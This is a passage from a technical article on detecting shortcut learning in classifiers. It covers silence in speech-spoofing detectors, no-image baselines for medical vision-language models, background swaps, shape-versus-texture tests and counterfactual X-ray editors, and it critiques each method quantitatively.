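The first second is also a fairer test in some datasets than in others. It contained no detectable speech in 85% of TORGO recordings but in only 10% of Neurovoz recordings, so a good score on Neurovoz may come from legitimate evidence in the voice. Everyone in UCLASS stutters, so Jouaiti and Ma predicted where each recording took place, and background noise is legitimate evidence of that. The noise would support a shortcut only in a dataset where patients and healthy speakers were recorded at different sites.

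Jouaiti and Ma trained a new classifier for each condition, so the scores show that cues exist outside the speech, but not that a classifier trained on full recordings uses them. They also trained some classifiers on the first second and tested them on full recordings, with scores of 0.65 to 0.84, so what those classifiers had learned was still useful later in the recording. Training on full recordings and testing on silence would reveal more about an ordinary classifier.

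### Questions about missing pictures

A vision-language model accepts images as well as text, and developers often measure its vision with multiple-choice questions about images. Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Readiness*, removed the images from medical questions published by two journals. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 80.9% to 67.6% on questions from NEJM and from 86.6% to 82.9% on those from JAMA. But the text of these questions describes the patient's case, so a good doctor could also answer some of them without the image.

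Gu and colleagues therefore selected 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed were impossible to answer without the image. Many only ask for the diagnosis. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on newer models, using benchmarks that include MicroVQA (microscopy) and MedXpertQA (general medicine). In the table, guessing would score 20% on every benchmark, and the no-image figures for the last two are calculated from counts of correct answers.

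| Questions | Model | With image | Without image |
|---|---|---|---|
| NEJM, image required | GPT-4o | 46.3% | 3.4% |
| NEJM, image required | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.4% | 37.1% |
| NEJM, image required | GPT-5 | 66.3% | 37.7% |
| MicroVQA | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.5% | 44.9% |
| MicroVQA | GPT-5.1 | 61.5% | 43.8% |
| MicroVQA | Gemini 3 Pro | 68.8% | 32.1% |
| MedXpertQA | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.9% | 49.2% |
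| MedXpertQA | GPT-5.1 | 65.5% | 43.9% |
| MedXpertQA | Gemini 3 Pro | 77.8% | 37.9% |

GPT-4o scored far below chance because it often refused to answer. A tester who counted refusals as wrong answers and looked only at accuracy might conclude that the text contained no cue, though GPT-5 used one in the same questions. The cue seems to involve the wrong options, because when Gu and colleagues replaced all four with options from other questions, GPT-5's accuracy without the image fell to exactly 20%.

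Asadi and colleagues report that, without images, four models kept on average 70% to 80% of their accuracy across six benchmarks. Lucky guesses inflate this ratio. On five-option questions, a model that scores 60% with images and guesses at random without them would still score about 20%, a third of its original accuracy. The ratio also varies between models. By the counts above, Gemini 3 Pro kept only about half of its accuracy.

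They also trained a small text-only model on questions from a chest X-ray benchmark with the images removed. On held-out questions, it beat all the leading vision-language models, and it beat the radiologists by more than 10% on average. The benchmark clearly contains strong textual cues, though this result doesn't show that the leading models use the same ones.

The wording of the prompt also affects accuracy. When Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked it to guess, its accuracy fell on all three benchmarks they tried. A tester who always does this may underestimate what the model can get from the text.

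One way to clean up a benchmark is to remove every question that any of the tested models answers correctly without the image. Doing this left about a quarter of the questions in each of three benchmarks. But some questions are removed only because a model guessed correctly. If three models guessed independently among five options, at least one would be right on about $1-0.8^3$, or 49%, of the questions, even if the text contained no cue.

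### Better baselines, and models that decline

Other work from 2026 shows that these scores can mislead when a model favors one answer. In *ModaLens* (2026), a model got 84.6% of questions about medical images right from the question alone, but always answering "yes" would have earned the same score. Its accuracy was 50% when averaged over the questions whose correct answer was "yes" and those whose correct answer was "no". Two small models in *LiteMedCoT-VL* (2026) scored 21.9% without images, below the 25% expected by chance, apparently because they kept choosing the same answer position.

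*JMed48k* (2026), a benchmark of Japanese licensing questions, sorts each model's answers into four groups: right with and without the image, right only with it, right only without it, and wrong both times. This shows gains and losses separately, whereas they can cancel out when only the drop in accuracy is measured. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) compares no image with random noise and with a photograph of a cat, to separate the effect of losing the X-ray from the effect of an empty input.

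Models tested in 2026 still often answered correctly without the image. In *OpenMedReason* (2026), replacing the image with a blank picture lowered Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy from 72.0% to 54.9% and Claude Haiku 4.5's from 57.3% to 43.3%. Models in *Polish Medical Visual Question Answering* (2026) generally did better without the image than without the question text. Two versions of the pathology model in *PathoJev* (2026) had almost the same accuracy on one benchmark with images, 94.6% and 95.1%. Without images, the smaller version scored 62.1% and the larger one 86.2%.

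Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, offer an explanation based on the training objective. Let $Q$ be the question, $V$ the image and $A$ the answer. Standard training minimises a loss that is low when the model gives the correct answer a high probability. The lowest possible average loss is $H(A\mid Q,V)$ for a model that uses the image and $H(A\mid Q)$ for one that ignores it, where $H$ measures the uncertainty that remains about the answer. The cost of ignoring the image is the difference:

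$$H(A\mid Q)-H(A\mid Q,V)=I(A;V\mid Q)$$

The right-hand side is the information the image adds once the question is known. If the text already predicts most answers, the image adds little, and training barely favours a model that uses the image over one that ignores it. The result doesn't show which of these models will come out of training.

Ordinary training also includes no examples of what to do when the image is missing. Ahmed and colleagues trained models to decline when the picture was blank or wrong. The share of these inputs that the models answered as if they had the right picture fell from 45–88% to 3–18%. But one of the models also refused 3.5% to 25% of valid questions, depending on the training run.

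Removing the image would reveal little about such a model, because the model would usually decline to answer. It might still answer from the text whenever the picture looked plausible. Most of the remaining failures that Ahmed and colleagues found involved a wrong picture of the right kind, such as another patient's X-ray. To find out what the model relies on, the tester has to keep the picture plausible but change what it shows.

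## Adding, swapping and suppressing cues

A tester who suspects a particular cue can add it where it does not belong, weaken it, or swap it for the cue of another class. Adding the cue shows whether it can shift the model's predictions towards a label, and weakening it shows whether the model relies on it. Swapping combines the two changes, since it removes a cue for the correct label and adds one for a wrong label.

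### Silence in faked speech

Systems that verify people by their voices need to detect fakes. ASVspoof, a series of public competitions, provides recordings for training detectors. In *Ensemble Models for Spoofing Detection in Automatic Speaker Verification*, Chettri, Stoller and colleagues (2019) studied replay attacks, in which an attacker plays a recording of the speaker into the microphone. Their convolutional network did much better on the last four seconds of each recording than on the first four. The fake recordings tended to end with a longer silence than the genuine ones.

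Chettri and colleagues then removed the silence from the training recordings, the test recordings or both. The table gives equal error rates, measured at the threshold where the share of fakes the detector accepts equals the share of genuine recordings it rejects. Guessing gives 50%. The two baselines are mixture models, which score short frames of sound separately and average the results.

| Detector | Silence kept | Removed from test only | Removed from training only | Removed from both |
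|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network using the last four seconds | 5.98% | 19.8% | 11.20% | 12.85% |
| First baseline | 9.18% | 13.27% | 54.76% | 41.09% |
| Second baseline | 10.06% | 15.59% | 57.98% | 58.71% |

Removing silence from only the test recordings is the perturbation test, since it leaves the trained detector unchanged. Doing so more than tripled the network's error rate. It also fits more speech into the four-second window, but extra speech should help the network, so this side effect is unlikely to explain the rise.

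The baselines' results are harder to interpret. When Chettri and colleagues removed silence from both sets, the baselines did little better than guessing, or worse. The researchers suggest that, without silence, genuine and fake speech are too similar for such models to tell apart. But the original baselines had error rates of only 13% to 16% on the same silence-free recordings, so this similarity can't be the whole explanation. According to Liu and colleagues, a later study by Chettri and others argued that any visible difference between the classes, such as the distribution of silence, can bias a detector.

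Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Silence on Speech Anti-Spoofing*, studied synthetic speech from the same competition, but there more silence suggests a genuine recording. Genuine recordings were about 40% silence on average, while most text-to-speech programs produced much less. A detector trained on this dataset might therefore classify a recording with long silences as genuine, even if one trained on the other dataset would classify it as fake.

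The researchers cut all the silence out of the test recordings. In separate tests, they added silence or noise to the start and end of only the fake recordings. The table gives equal error rates for three neural networks.

| Detector | Unedited | All silence removed | Genuine silence added to fakes | Silence from other fakes added | White noise added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SENet | 1.1% | 25.5% | 23.1% | 2.7% | 2.9% |
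| LCNN | 6.8% | 28.7% | 25.4% | 5.1% | 9.3% |
| AASIST | 1.6% | 23.8% | 15.9% | 10.1% | 12.6% |

The irrelevance assumption is safer for adding silence than for removing it, because a fake with an added pause is still a fake. Removing every pause also removes breathing sounds, which may be legitimate evidence of a living speaker, and joins pieces of speech that were originally separate.

Adding silence from other fakes is a control because it lengthens the recording just as genuine silence does. This control had little effect on SENet, so the detector must respond to something in the genuine silence besides its length. For AASIST, more than half of the rise remained. AASIST may be responding to the amount of silence, but all three detectors take a fixed length of sound, so the added silence may also have pushed speech out of the input.

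The effect also varies widely between attacks, which the overall rates don't show. Removing silence raised AASIST's error rate from 1.2% to 51.3% on speech from one text-to-speech program, but only from 0.04% to 0.67% on speech from another. A test using only the second program would have missed most of AASIST's reliance on silence.

Retraining on speech without silence helped mainly with attacks from programs that also appeared in the training data, where AASIST's error rate fell to 1.3%. On the main test set, where most programs were new, the error rate was still 21.0%.

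### Swapping backgrounds

In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) swapped the backgrounds of photographs to measure how much image classifiers depend on them. They grouped photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, into nine classes, such as dog, bird and insect. They cut out each object with a segmentation program and pasted it onto a background from another photograph.

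Cutting and pasting leaves flaws, such as rough edges, so Xiao and colleagues used the same kind of control as in the invented bird-photograph example. They made one set of images with backgrounds from the object's own class and another with backgrounds from random classes. An insect might appear on another insect's background in the first set and on a fish's in the second. Both sets have the flaws, so the difference in accuracy between them, which the researchers call the *background gap*, should reflect the class information in the background.

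The table shows why this control matters. Both rows are for ResNet-50, with different training data.

| Training data | Original images | Background from same class | Background from random class | Background gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of ImageNet | 96.2% | 82.3% | 76.3% | 6.0 points |
| Images from the nine classes only | 96.3% | 89.9% | 75.6% | 14.3 points |

Random backgrounds lower the two networks' accuracy by similar amounts, 19.9 and 20.7 points, but the second network's background gap is more than twice as large. Most of the first network's drop appears even when the new background comes from the right class. A tester who compared only the original images with the random backgrounds could therefore wrongly conclude that the two networks depend on backgrounds about equally. Xiao and colleagues tested whether finer classes or more training data explained the difference in gaps,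 but neither explained much of it.

The gap is slightly too small because about one random background in nine comes from the right class by chance. The control assumes that editing flaws do equal damage in both sets. If a rough edge makes an object harder to recognise, the network may rely more on the background than it would with an ordinary photograph.

Two other figures from the same experiments need more caution. Xiao and colleagues report that networks trained on the nine classes needed the background to classify about 35% of images correctly. They counted images that a network classified correctly at first but misclassified once the object was pasted onto a random background, so the figure includes errors caused by the cutting and pasting. They also found that 87.5% of objects had at least one background that made a network predict the background's class. This figure comes from a search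 for the worst case, so, like the results of deflation, it depends on how many alternatives they tried.

Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, graded mismatches between object and background by distance instead of comparing only matching and random backgrounds. They removed the objects from 1,137 photographs, filled the gaps and pasted in objects from classes at different distances from the original one. Accuracy fell by about 9 to 19 points between the closest and the most distant pairings, and it fell in all 35 models. Every image compared was a composite, so pasting alone can't explain the decline. The decline also remained after statistical controls for the object's size, its position and the sharpness of its outline.

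The average again hides opposite effects, because accuracy rose with distance for a minority of backgrounds, mostly scenes with buildings or other signs of people. The result also depends on the measure of distance. Bersch and colleagues derived theirs from the internal weights of ten image classifiers, and distances based on word meanings gave different curves. The steady decline therefore applies to distance between classes as classifiers represent them, which may not match how unrelated a person would consider those classes.

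### Shape against texture

In a background swap, the tester knows the correct answer because the object stays the same. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, instead created images with no single correct answer. They used style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another. One image showed a cat with the skin of an elephant, and ResNet-50 labelled it "Indian elephant".

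The researchers had first tried removing texture by reducing objects to black silhouettes or outlines. Convolutional networks did much worse than people on these images, but this could be because the images looked nothing like the photographs the networks had trained on. Images that combined two cues kept more of the statistics of a natural image.

They made 1,280 such *cue-conflict images* in 16 categories and counted how often each answer matched the shape ($n_s$) or the texture ($n_t$). The *shape bias* is the shape's share of those answers:

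$$\text{shape bias}=\frac{n_s}{n_s+n_t}$$

Shape bias was 95.9% for people and 22.1% for ResNet-50. Three other convolutional networks scored between 17.2% and 42.9%. Training ResNet-50 on images repainted in the style of random paintings, which made texture useless as a cue, raised its shape bias to 81%. Many researchers concluded from the experiment that convolutional networks recognise objects mainly by texture, and the experiment became the standard test of the question.

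### The case against the conflict images

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, raised three objections to the method:

- The textures also carry colour and pieces of shape. In one image, a boat has the texture of a chair, and parts of the chair's outline are still visible. This is a failure of isolation.
- Style transfer covers the whole picture, including the background, with the texture. Convolutional networks combine evidence from all positions, so the texture has more places from which to influence the answer.
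- People answered by clicking on icons that showed the outlines of objects, which may have encouraged them to match shapes.

The third objection concerns only the human results, so it can't explain why the networks classified images by texture. The second is more serious, because a network with no general preference for texture could still classify by whichever cue fills more of the image.

Burgert and colleagues also objected to the idea behind the test, because when cues conflict, a model may follow one because it is more prominent, even if the model could do without it. They therefore weakened one feature at a time in ordinary photographs and measured how much accuracy remained.

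To disrupt shape, they cut the image into a grid and shuffled or rotated the patches. To reduce texture, they used a Gaussian blur, which smooths everything, or a bilateral filter, which smooths surfaces but tries to preserve edges. To suppress colour, they converted the image to greyscale or shuffled the colour channels.

They checked the shape and texture edits with four measurements on 800 images. An unedited image scores 1 on all four. *Local variance* is the average variation in brightness within small windows, and *high-frequency energy* is the share of the image's energy in fine detail. Both should fall when texture disappears. *Edge similarity* and *gradient correlation* compare the edited image's edges and brightness gradients with those of the original, and both should fall when shape disappears.

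| Edit | Local variance | High-frequency energy | Edge similarity | Gradient correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bilateral filter | 0.548 | 0.493 | 0.737 | 0.855 |
| Gaussian blur | 0.392 | 0.306 | 0.744 | 0.579 |
| Patches shuffled, 6 × 6 grid | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.205 | 0.147 |
| Patches rotated, 6 × 6 grid | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.339 | 0.247 |

These measurements test effectiveness and, to some extent, isolation. Shuffling seems to destroy shape and leave texture untouched. However, Burgert and colleagues capped both texture measurements at 1. With $\phi$ for the local variance or the high-frequency energy of an image, $x$ for the original and $\hat x$ for the edited version, the score is

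$$\min\left(1,\frac{\phi(\hat x)}{\phi(x)}\right)$$

This check gives an increase the same score as no change, so it could not have detected the fine detail that shuffling should add by creating sharp borders between patches.

### What people and networks kept

Burgert and colleagues tested 20 people and a range of networks on the 800 photographs, which again covered 16 categories. People saw each image for a fifth of a second and chose its category from a list of names instead of icons. The table gives accuracy after each edit as a percentage of accuracy on the unedited photographs. ConvNeXtV2 is a more recent convolutional network.

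| | Shuffled, 3 × 3 | Shuffled, 6 × 6 | Bilateral filter | Greyscale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.9% | 64.7% | 92.5% | 96.9% |

Shuffling images in a fine grid hurt performance far more than smoothing their texture. Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks are not inherently biased towards texture and rely mostly on local shape, meaning the parts of an object and their contours. They add that modern training can greatly reduce this reliance. The pattern also varied with the subject. Networks trained on satellite and aerial images were hurt more by suppressing texture, and those trained on medical images were hurt more by removing colour.

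### Preference and dependence

Both experiments' results for ResNet-50 can be correct, because the experiments measure different quantities. Cue-conflict tests measure *preference*, or which cue the model follows when two cues point to different classes, while suppression tests measure *dependence*, or how much accuracy the model loses when one cue is weakened.

Suppressing a cue and swapping it can give very different results. A hypothetical classifier gives each label 2 points if the picture has the right shape and 3 points if it has the right texture, then picks the label with the most points. An ordinary cat gets 5 points for "cat". If the tester removes the texture, "cat" still gets 2 points and every other label gets none, so the answer stays correct. Removing only the shape doesn't change the answer either. But a cat with elephant skin gets 2 points for "cat" and 3 for "elephant",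 so the classifier answers "elephant". The swap shows that the classifier always prefers texture when the two cues conflict, which the removal tests miss because either cue is enough for a correct answer.

Conversely, suppose another classifier gives shape more weight than texture, but half of the photographs it labels show objects whose shapes are mostly hidden. It would always follow shape on conflict images with clear shapes, yet removing texture from the ordinary photographs would make it lose about half of its correct answers.

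Preference is the better guide to how a model will behave if a cue starts to point to the wrong label, as when a cow stands on a beach. If the cue disappears, as when a camera produces blurred pictures, dependence is more informative. A tester looking for shortcuts usually needs to know both, because a model that passes a suppression test can still follow a misleading cue.

### Testing the suppression method

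Patch shuffling casts doubt on the familiarity assumption as well as the isolation assumption. Photographs aren't normally made of 36 rearranged squares, so a network may fail because of the borders between squares or because pieces of background now lie between pieces of the object. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that such artefacts may affect the results, but note that some modern training methods alter images in similar ways, for example by blanking out squares. ResNet50's improvement from 27.6% to 61.8% may therefore be partly due to training on altered images.

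Comparing the losses also assumes that the edits are equally strong. People kept 97.9% of their accuracy after the texture filter but only 76.3% after the fine shuffle, which suggests that the shuffle removed more of the information needed to recognise an object. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, tried to correct for this. They described each image with a fixed set of measurements that involve no neural network, and calculated how well these separated the 16 categories. Their measure of separability, $J$, is the spread between categories divided by the spread within them. The damage an edit does is

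$$\text{damage}=1-\frac{J_{\text{edited}}}{J_{\text{clean}}}$$

They replaced shuffling with *grid distortion*, which bends the image smoothly, and used Gaussian blur to reduce texture. At similar levels of damage, all five convolutional networks they tested lost more accuracy under blur than under distortion. This is the opposite of what Burgert and colleagues concluded, and it suggests a stronger dependence on texture.

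Much of the reversal seems to come from the new choice of edits, though, and matching the damage may not be the main reason for it. Jiang and colleagues also report results for one fixed strength of each edit, chosen without matching. At those strengths, four of the five networks already did worse under blur. ResNet50 kept 72% of its accuracy under distortion, even though the distortion lowered edge similarity about as much as shuffling a 6 × 6 grid does.

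Shuffling may have seemed to test shape when, because of the borders and mixed-up content, it partly tested tolerance for strange images. Alternatively, bending an image may leave its shapes easier to recognise than the measurements suggest. Jiang and colleagues show that those measurements can mislead, since moving a picture sideways by five pixels lowers its shape scores considerably without making the object harder to identify. Their own measure has a similar weakness, because two edits that damage a fixed set of measurements equally may not equally damage the information a network could use. For now, the ranking of shape and texture depends on the edits, and neither study establishes it for convolutional networks in general.

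### Repairing the conflict test

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, defend the aim of measuring preference between cues, but not the original cue-conflict images. People identified the shape in 78% of those images and the texture in 42%. If one cue is hard to see, a low score for it doesn't show that the viewer prefers the other.

They also criticise the shape bias for being a ratio. A model that identifies 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same score, 80%, as one that identifies 80% and 20%, so training could raise a model's shape bias just by making it worse at recognising texture. The usual scoring also considers only a small set of labels. If a network's first choice is "rabbit" and its second is "cat", the test may record "cat" because "rabbit" isn't on the list.

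Their replacement, REFINED-BIAS, contains 6,000 images from 20 categories. Half of the categories are easy to recognise by shape, such as hourglasses, and half by texture, such as strawberries. Shapes appear as white outlines on black, and textures as rearranged patches from inside the object. People recognised 99% of the shapes and 87% of the textures. To score a network, Kim and colleagues find the rank $r_i$ of the correct label among all the network's labels for each of $N$ images, and average the reciprocals:

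$$\text{sensitivity}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{r_i}$$

A correct first choice counts as 1 and a correct second choice as 1/2. Shape and texture get separate scores, which avoids the problem with the ratio. ResNet-50's preference for texture, calculated from the two scores, falls from 0.77 on the old images to 0.49 on the new ones.

The new images show one cue at a time, so the new figure measures something different from the old one and doesn't correct it. The invented classifier that gives 2 points for shape and 3 for texture would recognise every shape and every texture, and would score 0.5 for each. It would still call the cat with elephant skin an elephant. REFINED-BIAS usefully measures how well a model can use each cue alone, but it doesn't show which cue the model follows when the two conflict.

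Kim and colleagues also compared their benchmark with Burgert and colleagues' suppression benchmark, using networks whose training should have increased their preference for shape. Their own benchmark showed the expected increase for all four kinds of training, and the suppression benchmark did not. They count this against the suppression benchmark, but training a network to follow shape when it conflicts with another cue need not make the network lose more accuracy when shape is disrupted.

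## Generating edited images

A tester can cut a bird out of a photograph because the bird is in front of the scenery, but in a chest X-ray, everything between the source and the detector overlaps. A pacemaker covers part of the lung and ribs, and its wires run across the heart, so a tester who erases it has to draw what was hidden. Some features, such as age, have no outline, so an editor has to alter the whole image to show the same patient twenty years older.

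A generative model that has learned what such images look like can make both kinds of edit. This matters for medical classifiers because many cues come from treatment. For example, patients with heart disease often have pacemakers, so a classifier trained to detect an enlarged heart might detect the pacemaker instead.

### How the edit is made

Many of these editors treat an image $x$ as the product of its recorded attributes $a$, such as age or the presence of a pacemaker, and everything else about it, $u$, such as the shape of the ribs:

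$$x=g(u,a)$$

This is part of a *structural causal model*, in which each variable is a function of its direct causes and of independent noise. *Deep Structural Causal Models for Tractable Counterfactual Inference* (2020) uses neural networks for these functions and makes an edit in three steps:

1. *Abduction*: infer $u$ from the image and its attributes.
2. *Action*: change the chosen attribute, which turns $a$ into $a'$.
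3. *Prediction*: generate the new image, $x'=g(u,a')$, with the same $u$.

If the model includes effects of one attribute on another, changing the first also changes the second, as the definition of a counterfactual pair requires. But the method works only if $u$ and $a$ are separate. If $u$ still contains traces of the pacemaker, the new image may too.

Regenerating an image can also blur it. *Evaluating and Mitigating Bias in Image Classifiers* (2020) therefore compares a classifier's output on $g(u,a')$ with its output on $g(u,a)$ rather than on the original photograph, so that both images have the flaws regeneration causes.

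### Removing a pacemaker

Weng, Pegios and colleagues (2023) built an editor called FastDiME for *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation*. It uses a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from images. FastDiME adds noise to an X-ray and then removes it in steps. At each step, a classifier trained to recognise pacemakers steers the image towards having none. For medical images, the editor tries to minimise

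$$\lambda_c L_c(x')+\lambda_1\lVert x'-x\rVert_1$$

where $L_c$ is high while the classifier still detects a pacemaker, the second term is the distance from the original image, and the two $\lambda$s set their relative weight. Halfway through, FastDiME starts to mark the regions that differ most from the original and to restore everything outside them. This keeps the edit local.

To find out whether such edits can detect a shortcut, Weng and colleagues used planted shortcuts:

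1. They built three training sets for each cue, in which 100%, 75% or 50% of the diseased images contained it, and trained a classifier on each. In the 50% set, the cue says nothing about the disease.
2. They made a natural test set with the same correlation as the training set, and a balanced one in which the cue and the disease were unrelated.
3. They made a counterfactual test set by flipping the cue in every image of the balanced one.
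4. They compared the classifier's disease score for each balanced image with its score for the edited version.

If a classifier uses the cue, its accuracy should drop between the two natural test sets. Removing the cue should lower the disease score, and adding it should raise the score. Both shifts should be larger when the cue and the disease are more strongly correlated in the training data. The last row of cues in the table comes from photographs of faces, where the classifier predicts age and the planted cue is a smile.

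| Cue and label | Positive training images with cue | AUC, same mix | AUC, balanced | Mean absolute change in score | Mean change, cue removed | Mean change, cue added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pacemaker, enlarged heart | 100% | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.36 | −0.40 | +0.26 |
| | 75% | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.15 | −0.14 | +0.03 |
| | 50% | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.12 | +0.01 | +0.02 |
| Chest drain, collapsed lung | 100% | 0.98 | 0.65 | 0.13 | −0.04 | +0.22 |
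| | 75% | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.07 | −0.01 | +0.10 |
| | 50% | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.03 | +0.01 | +0.02 |
| Ruler, malignant skin lesion | 100% | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.19 | −0.15 | +0.20 |
| | 75% | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.10 | −0.01 | +0.09 |
| | 50% | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.09 | +0.04 | +0.03 |
| Smile, age | 100% | 0.98 | 0.65 | 0.32 | −0.36 | +0.27 |
| | 75% | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.17 | −0.18 | +0.04 |
| | 50% | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.14 | −0.09 | −0.04 |

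The expected pattern appears for all four cues. The edits also provide information beyond the fall in AUC. Weng and colleagues point out that if pacemakers usually appear together with text markers, the fall can't show which of the two the classifier uses.

But the absolute changes need a baseline. With pacemakers, the scores of the classifier trained on balanced data moved by 0.12 on average, so the 0.15 for the 75% classifier is weak evidence. The signed changes distinguish the two classifiers much better, at least when the pacemaker is removed.

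The size of a shift is a poor guide to how much a classifier relies on its cue. All three medical classifiers in the 100% rows had an AUC of 0.98 with the cue and did far worse on balanced data, yet removing the cue lowered their scores by 0.40 for pacemakers, 0.15 for rulers and 0.04 for drains. A likely reason is that the editor removed some cues more effectively than others. In a separate check on images that all contained the cue, FastDiME's removals changed confidence in its presence by an average of 0.76 for pacemakers, 0.37 for rulers and only 0.22 for drains, the same order as the score drops. A tester who only removed drains could have wrongly concluded that the classifier doesn't depend on them, because the effectiveness assumption failed.

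### Why the tested classifier should not guide the edit

FastDiME guides its edits with a classifier that recognises the cue and is separate from the disease classifier under test. The same software can work as a *counterfactual explainer*. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) describes such explainers as making a minimal change to an image that flips the model's own decision. A person then compares the original and edited images to see what the model relies on.

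Such edits are designed to flip the prediction, so their flip rate is almost no evidence of whether the classifier relies on a shortcut. FastDiME flipped 99% of a smile classifier's predictions when used this way.

Suppose a disease classifier adds 0.1 to its score when it detects a pacemaker, and predicts disease when the score is above 0.5. Of 100 X-rays with pacemakers, 5 score between 0.5 and 0.6 and the rest score higher. Removing every pacemaker lowers each score by 0.1 and flips 5 predictions, so the average effect is 0.1 and the flip rate is 5%. An explainer would keep changing each image until the prediction flipped, for example by shrinking the heart as well. Its flip rate would be close to 100% whether the pacemaker added 0.1, 0.5 or nothing to the score.

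The explainer also makes a different edit to each image, so averaging the changes in score doesn't isolate the effect of any one feature. A search guided by the tested classifier may find faint patterns that fool only that classifier, as with adversarial examples. Explainers can suggest a cue worth testing, but to measure how much the classifier relies on that cue on average, the tester has to choose the edit without using the classifier's outputs.

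### When the disease changes with the cue

The greatest danger comes from the editor's training data. If pacemakers in those data usually appear with enlarged hearts, the editor may learn to shrink the heart when it removes a pacemaker. A classifier that correctly relies only on the heart would then give a lower score, and the tester would report a shortcut that doesn't exist. This edit violates the isolation assumption, and it may also violate the irrelevance assumption, since the correct diagnosis may have changed.

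Weng and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They trained the medical cue classifiers only on images of diseased patients, so that signs of disease couldn't help predict the cue, and used the mask to limit what else changed. Their balanced classifiers provide some evidence that this worked. If removing a pacemaker had also removed signs of an enlarged heart, the balanced classifier's score should have fallen, but it hardly changed.

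The result for faces is less reassuring, because the balanced classifier's score fell both when the editor removed a smile and when it added one. If the classifier relied on smiles, the two edits should move its score in opposite directions, so some of this change probably comes from a side effect of the editing.

Correlations that an image editor has learned can cause visible side effects in its edits. *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* (2025) describes an editor that made some women look older by putting dark patches on their chins, because age and beards are correlated among the men in the data. *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance* (2025) reports that a standard way of strengthening edits in diffusion models also exaggerates attributes that should stay fixed. The paper addresses this by controlling those attributes separately from the ones being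 edited.

### Three checks on the editor

Nobody has a photograph of the same patient at the same moment without the pacemaker, so the tester can't compare an edited image with a real one. In *Measuring axiomatic soundness of counterfactual image models*, Monteiro, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) instead check three properties that counterfactuals have in every causal model. Let $f(x,a,a')$ be the editor's output when it changes the attributes of $x$ from $a$ to $a'$.

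- *Composition*: an edit that changes nothing should return the same image, so $f(x,a,a)=x$. If the tester asks for a smile on a face that is already smiling, the face should stay as it is.
- *Reversibility*: changing an attribute and changing it back should restore the image, so $f(f(x,a,a'),a',a)=x$. A red digit that becomes blue and then red again should look as it did at first.
- *Effectiveness*: the edited image should have the requested attribute. If the tester turns a 3 into a 7, a separate classifier should read a 7.

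The tester measures the first two as distances between images. Reversibility applies only if the edit loses no information. After an edit removes a pacemaker, for example, the image may no longer show where it was, so a good editor could put it back in a different place.

Monteiro and colleagues tried the checks on handwritten digits in various colours. The table shows how well editors changed the digit while keeping its hue. Lower is better in every column except the third.

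| Editor | Distance after an empty edit | Correct new digit | Error in hue, % of the range | Distance after changing the digit and back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Returns the image unchanged | 0 | 10.5% | 1.4 | 0 |
| Ignores the image and draws a new one with the requested attributes | 19.0 | 97.1% | 1.3 | 19.0 |
| Autoencoder trained on digits with random hues | 6.3 | 97.2% | 1.5 | 8.1 |
| Same, but each digit has its own range of hues | 11.2 | 94.7% | 14.2 | 13.3 |
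| Same, but 1% of the images have random hues | 6.7 | 95.5% | 3.9 | 9.1 |

The first two editors are useless, but each scores very well on part of the table, so a tester needs all three checks. The fourth editor shows the danger of biased training data, because it can't change a digit without also changing its hue. Making 1% of the hues random cut the error from 14.2 to 3.9, and resampling the data to break the link between digit and hue lowered it further, to 3.1.

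The checks can also conflict. Monteiro and colleagues used a face editor that let them choose how many of 42 internal variables to carry over from the original image. Carrying over all of them preserved the face but often failed to change the smile as requested. Carrying over only 8 made requested changes succeed more often, but an edit that requested no change altered the image almost six times as much.

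An editor can pass all three checks and still be unsafe for detecting shortcuts. Suppose it shrinks the heart whenever it removes a pacemaker and enlarges it whenever it adds one. An empty edit changes nothing, removing the pacemaker and adding it back restores the original, and a pacemaker detector confirms the removal. The editor behaves consistently with an incorrect causal model, and the tester would notice only by thinking to measure the heart as well.

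*Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport* (2025) says effectiveness is typically the hardest property to measure without bias, since the tester needs a reliable way to check whether the edit worked. Testers usually use another classifier, which can learn shortcuts of its own. When Monteiro and colleagues trained theirs on digits whose hues were mostly tied to their shapes, its accuracy at recognizing digits fell from 99.2% to 90.7%.

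The choice of classifier used to check edits matters for X-rays too. In *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026) used six public classifiers to test whether their editor, RadCF, had added or removed fluid around the lungs (an effusion). The measured success rate ranged from 32% to 47% on identical images. A rival editor, fine-tuned to score well on a set of classifiers, had a 99% success rate on the study's main scoring classifier but 63% to 77% on the six outside ones. The scoring classifiers ranked the editors in largely the same order, so they are more useful for comparing editors than for estimating how often an edit works.

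### Changing the view of an X-ray

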